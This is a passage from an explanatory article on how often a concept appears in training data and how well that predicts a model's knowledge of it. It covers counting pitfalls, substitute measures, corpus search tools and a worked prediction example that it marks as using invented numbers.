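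A good score on combinations does not prove that the model understands them. Guo and Wray (2026), in *Better Retrieval, Not Better Binding*, tested a video model on kitchen actions such as "cut onion". The model retrieved an action better if its verb and noun had appeared together more often in the training data, even after the researchers controlled for how common each word was. For more frequent pairs, it was better at distinguishing actions that differed only in the noun ("cut onion" and "cut tomato"), but slightly worse when only the verb differed ("cut onion" and "wash onion"). Adjusting the model's scores according to the training-data counts improved retrieval but barely changed how well it matched verbs to nouns. Some of the link between counts and scores may therefore arise because a model can do better on the test by favoring familiar answers.

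### Deciding what to count

Because accuracy depends on the logarithm of frequency, small counting errors have little effect on the predicted accuracy. With a slope of 8 points per tenfold increase in frequency, a count that is double the true count raises the prediction by 2.4 points. A count that is 50 times the true count raises it by nearly 14.

Ambiguous words can easily cause large errors in concept counts. If "lead" occurs a million times in a corpus but refers to the metal in only 20,000 cases, counting every match overstates the metal's frequency fifty-fold. Reading a random sample of the matches would reveal the error and give a correction factor. Researchers can also drop ambiguous names. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, had GPT-4.1 remove names such as "us" for the United States. This prevents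 huge overcounts but also discards genuine mentions.

Most entities have several names, so counting only one underestimates how often an entity appears. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues, 2026) asked 13 models about the same facts using different names. Pythia-12B correctly answered that David Guetta is a DJ, but said that Jack Back, one of his pseudonyms, is an actor. When questions used an entity's main name, accuracy was consistently linked to total mentions under all names, but not to mentions of the main name after controlling for that total. When they used an alternative name, accuracy was usually linked to both the total and the mentions of that name. It therefore makes sense to count mentions under all names, but to expect lower accuracy when a question uses a rare one.

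*The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models* (2024) counts captions that contain any synonym of a concept, then tests the model with the most frequent synonym, such as "ATM" instead of "cash machine". This can improve recognition without changing the model.

Entity-linking software tries to solve both problems by deciding which entity each name refers to, but it works better for common names. In their analysis of one corpus, Nishida and colleagues excluded any name that the software had never matched to the right entity, which left only 4,284 of their 30,560 combinations of a fact and a name.

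The right count depends on what is being predicted. Counting mentions of a concept is a natural choice for predicting whether a model recognizes it. For a fact, one would also count how often the subject and object occur together, although the studies of linear representations disagree on which count predicts best. For combinations of concepts, pointwise mutual information (PMI) is more informative than the number of joint occurrences, which is high for any two common words.

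Duplicates can make an obscure subject look common. According to *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), the caption "Front Cover" occurs 1,003,863 times in LAION-2B-en, a large image collection, and "Pointwise: Reliable CFD meshing" occurs 319,524 times. A simple search would make meshing, a step in engineering simulations, look like a popular subject for photographs. But removing every duplicate could also be a mistake, because models learn from repetition, as Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments showed. Counting both total and distinct mentions shows how much difference the duplicates make.

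### Substitutes when the data are closed

Wikipedia page views, a common substitute for training-data counts, can separate famous entities from obscure ones but are almost useless for ranking the obscure ones. Mozafari and colleagues compared page views with counts in the 7.4 trillion tokens used to train OLMo 3, for 2,000 people, places, organizations, artworks and products. The average rank correlation was 0.76, but they had chosen entities from the two ends of the frequency range, which makes a high correlation easier to achieve. The correlation was only 0.10 within the rare half and 0.41 within the common half.

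Page views also match poorly with how often Wikipedia mentions an entity. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.34. *KGHaluBench* (2026) combines page views with other measures of popularity, such as the length of an entity's article and its number of links. This may reduce random errors, but not errors that all the measures share.

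The model's own judgments may be a better substitute. Mozafari and colleagues asked a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model which of two entities was more popular and turned its answers into a ranking. The ranking correlated with the counts at 0.80 overall and 0.31 among rare entities. A researcher with access to the model's activations could also estimate frequency from its linear representations. Another option is to count concepts in an open collection from a similar source. In the study by Udandarao and colleagues, concept frequencies in four image collections correlated with one another at 0.63 to 0.97, even though the collections differed greatly in size and filtering.

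### Searching trillions of words

Reading the whole corpus for every query would take far too long, so search tools build an index first. A common type is a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that starts there. This puts all occurrences of a phrase next to each other, so the software can count them by finding the first and last. Each step of the search halves the remaining list, so finding each end among a trillion positions takes about 40 steps.

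*Infini-gram* (2024) provides such counts for open corpora and can also find documents that contain a combination of phrases. To build an index for the OLMo 3 corpus, Mozafari and colleagues needed 16 large machines for seven days and about 100 terabytes of storage. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) uses a different kind of index that takes up 7% as much space as a suffix array.

Exact search has limits, some of which *Counting Clues* (2025) describes. Infini-gram searches for tokens, so it treats "lead" and "Lead" as different terms, as it does versions with and without a space in front. An "or" clause can contain at most four alternatives, so these four forms fill it. Searches for two terms together cover a window of at most 1,000 tokens, which may be shorter than the sequences a model trains on.

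*SoftMatcha 2* (2026) searches 1.4 trillion tokens in under 0.3 seconds and finds both exact matches and phrases in which a word is missing, added or replaced by a similar one. The user then has to decide which of the inexact matches still refer to the concept. None of these tools can reliably find indirect mentions, such as "the team". The index must also match the model's training data, including any pages the developers repeated.

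### A worked prediction

Suppose a researcher wants to predict how well a model represents musical instruments. The researcher counts mentions of five instruments and asks the model 20 questions about each. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Instrument | Mentions | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| piano | 1,000,000 | 95% |
| banjo | 100,000 | 85% |
| hurdy-gurdy | 10,000 | 45% |
| crumhorn | 1,000 | 20% |
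| arpeggione | 100 | 5% |

A straight line would eventually predict scores below 0% or above 100%, so the researcher fits an S-curve. This means converting each score p to its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and fitting a line to those against the logarithm of the count. The line has a slope of about 1.5 and crosses zero at about 10,000 mentions, which gives

predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.5 (log₁₀ count − 4)))

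The threshold frequency is therefore 10,000. The researcher uses the curve to predict scores for four more instruments before testing the model on them.

| Instrument | Mentions | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| bagpipes | 30,000 | 67% | 70% |
| cornamuse | 300 | 9% | 10% |
| glockenspiel | 300,000 | 90% | 50% |
| tenor banjo | 3,000 | 31% | 80% |

With 20 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 11 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the last two errors.

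The model represents the glockenspiel less well than its number of mentions suggests. In a sample that the researcher reads, most mentions come from the menus of online music shops, where information about the instrument does little to help predict the next word. The glockenspiel is therefore less important for prediction than its frequency implies. If only 10,000 mentions are in text about the instrument, the curve predicts 50%, which matches the result.

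The tenor banjo has the opposite problem. Its full name is rare in the training data, but the model has learned what a banjo is and what "tenor" means for other instruments. If "tenor" and "banjo" each occur 100,000 times, the geometric mean of their counts is also 100,000, and the curve predicts 82%.

Errors are easy to explain once the result is known. To test these corrections, the researcher should write them down as rules, such as ignoring shop menus and using the parts of a compound name, and then apply them to instruments the model has not been tested on.

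### What else predicts success

Model size can matter more than frequency. In Smith and colleagues' tests of scholarly references, size alone explained 42% of the variation in scores across 16 models and 24 topics, and the amount of literature on a topic explained a further 18%. Because the threshold frequency falls steeply as models grow, a threshold measured in a small model poorly predicts the threshold in a large one.

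Frequency also predicts performance less well when a model does well on nearly everything. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the rank correlation between topic frequency and score was only 0.02, although the model still did badly on a topic with 32 works.

About 40% of the variation in that study remained unexplained. Models of equal size but with different training differed by up to 0.23 points on a scale from 0 to 1. The choice of data had a large effect in image models too. Udandarao and colleagues compared two CLIP models of the same design, one trained on the CommonPool dataset and the other on DataComp. They scored similarly on ImageNet (76% and 79%) but further apart on the rare concepts (47% and 63%). These comparisons don't isolate data quality, because the training can differ in other ways.

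A concept's complexity also affects how well a model represents it, as the controlled experiments on easy and hard features showed. No study here measures complexity and frequency together across thousands of real concepts, so frequency counts might be most reliable for comparing concepts of the same kind, such as two capitals or two species of bird.

Synthetic data can teach a model to use what it has read about an entity. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to answer questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Early in training, the models tended to choose the country they had seen more often. They learned to compare areas only if synthetic examples of the task made up at least 0.1% of the data; 0.01% was not enough. When the researchers made all countries about equally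 frequent, the models favored common ones less and learned the task sooner.

Text added late in training does not have the same effect as text present from the start. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) describes a 1-billion-parameter model trained for 100 passes on documents about certain entities. It kept getting better at predicting the text for a while, but its recall of facts peaked after three to five passes and then collapsed. An entity's frequency in the original training data was the strongest predictor of whether models learned or retained updated facts about it.

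A model may also have stored a fact but be unable to produce it immediately. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) finds that reasoning before answering recovers 40% to 65% of such facts, with especially large gains for rare ones. A curve fitted to immediate answers can therefore underestimate how many rare facts a model can produce when it reasons first.

### When to count and when to test

Concept counts are good enough for deciding which subjects need more training data, and developers already use them to make image collections more even. *PolyGen* (2026) keeps every caption for concepts with up to 30 mentions and gives more common concepts a sampling probability of 30 divided by their count, so a concept with 3,000 mentions has a probability of 1%. This rule and deduplication cut 100 million generated captions to 13.1 million. *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (2025) also samples images in inverse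 proportion to the frequency of their concepts, and *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026) groups similar images and rebalances the groups.

Even for predicting which concepts a model will represent well, measurements from the model can be better than concept counts. In *Imbalance in Balance* (2025), an image generator succeeded on 33.3% of prompts before rebalancing, 49.3% when the training weights came from concept counts, and 65.7% when they came from the model.

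Counting how often a concept appears in the training data is not enough when the answer for that particular concept matters, such as whether a medical AI assistant represents a rare disease well or whether filtering has removed a dangerous subject from a model. The prediction could be badly wrong if the concept's name is ambiguous, the combination of concepts is unusual, the search of the data is incomplete, or the only available count is a proxy for the frequency of something obscure.

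A direct test should use several names for the concept and should not reward guessing the more famous answer. In Chan and colleagues' data, larger countries tended to be mentioned more often, with a correlation of 0.62 on logarithmic scales. A model could therefore do quite well at comparing areas by picking the country mentioned more often, without knowing any areas. The test would expose this if it included enough pairs in which the smaller country is mentioned more often.

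Counts can still help decide which concepts to test when there isn't time to test them all. In the instrument example, the model almost certainly represents the piano well and the arpeggione poorly. Tests are most informative for instruments with around 10,000 mentions, where the curve predicts a score of about 50%, and for those whose counts may be unreliable because of their names or sources.
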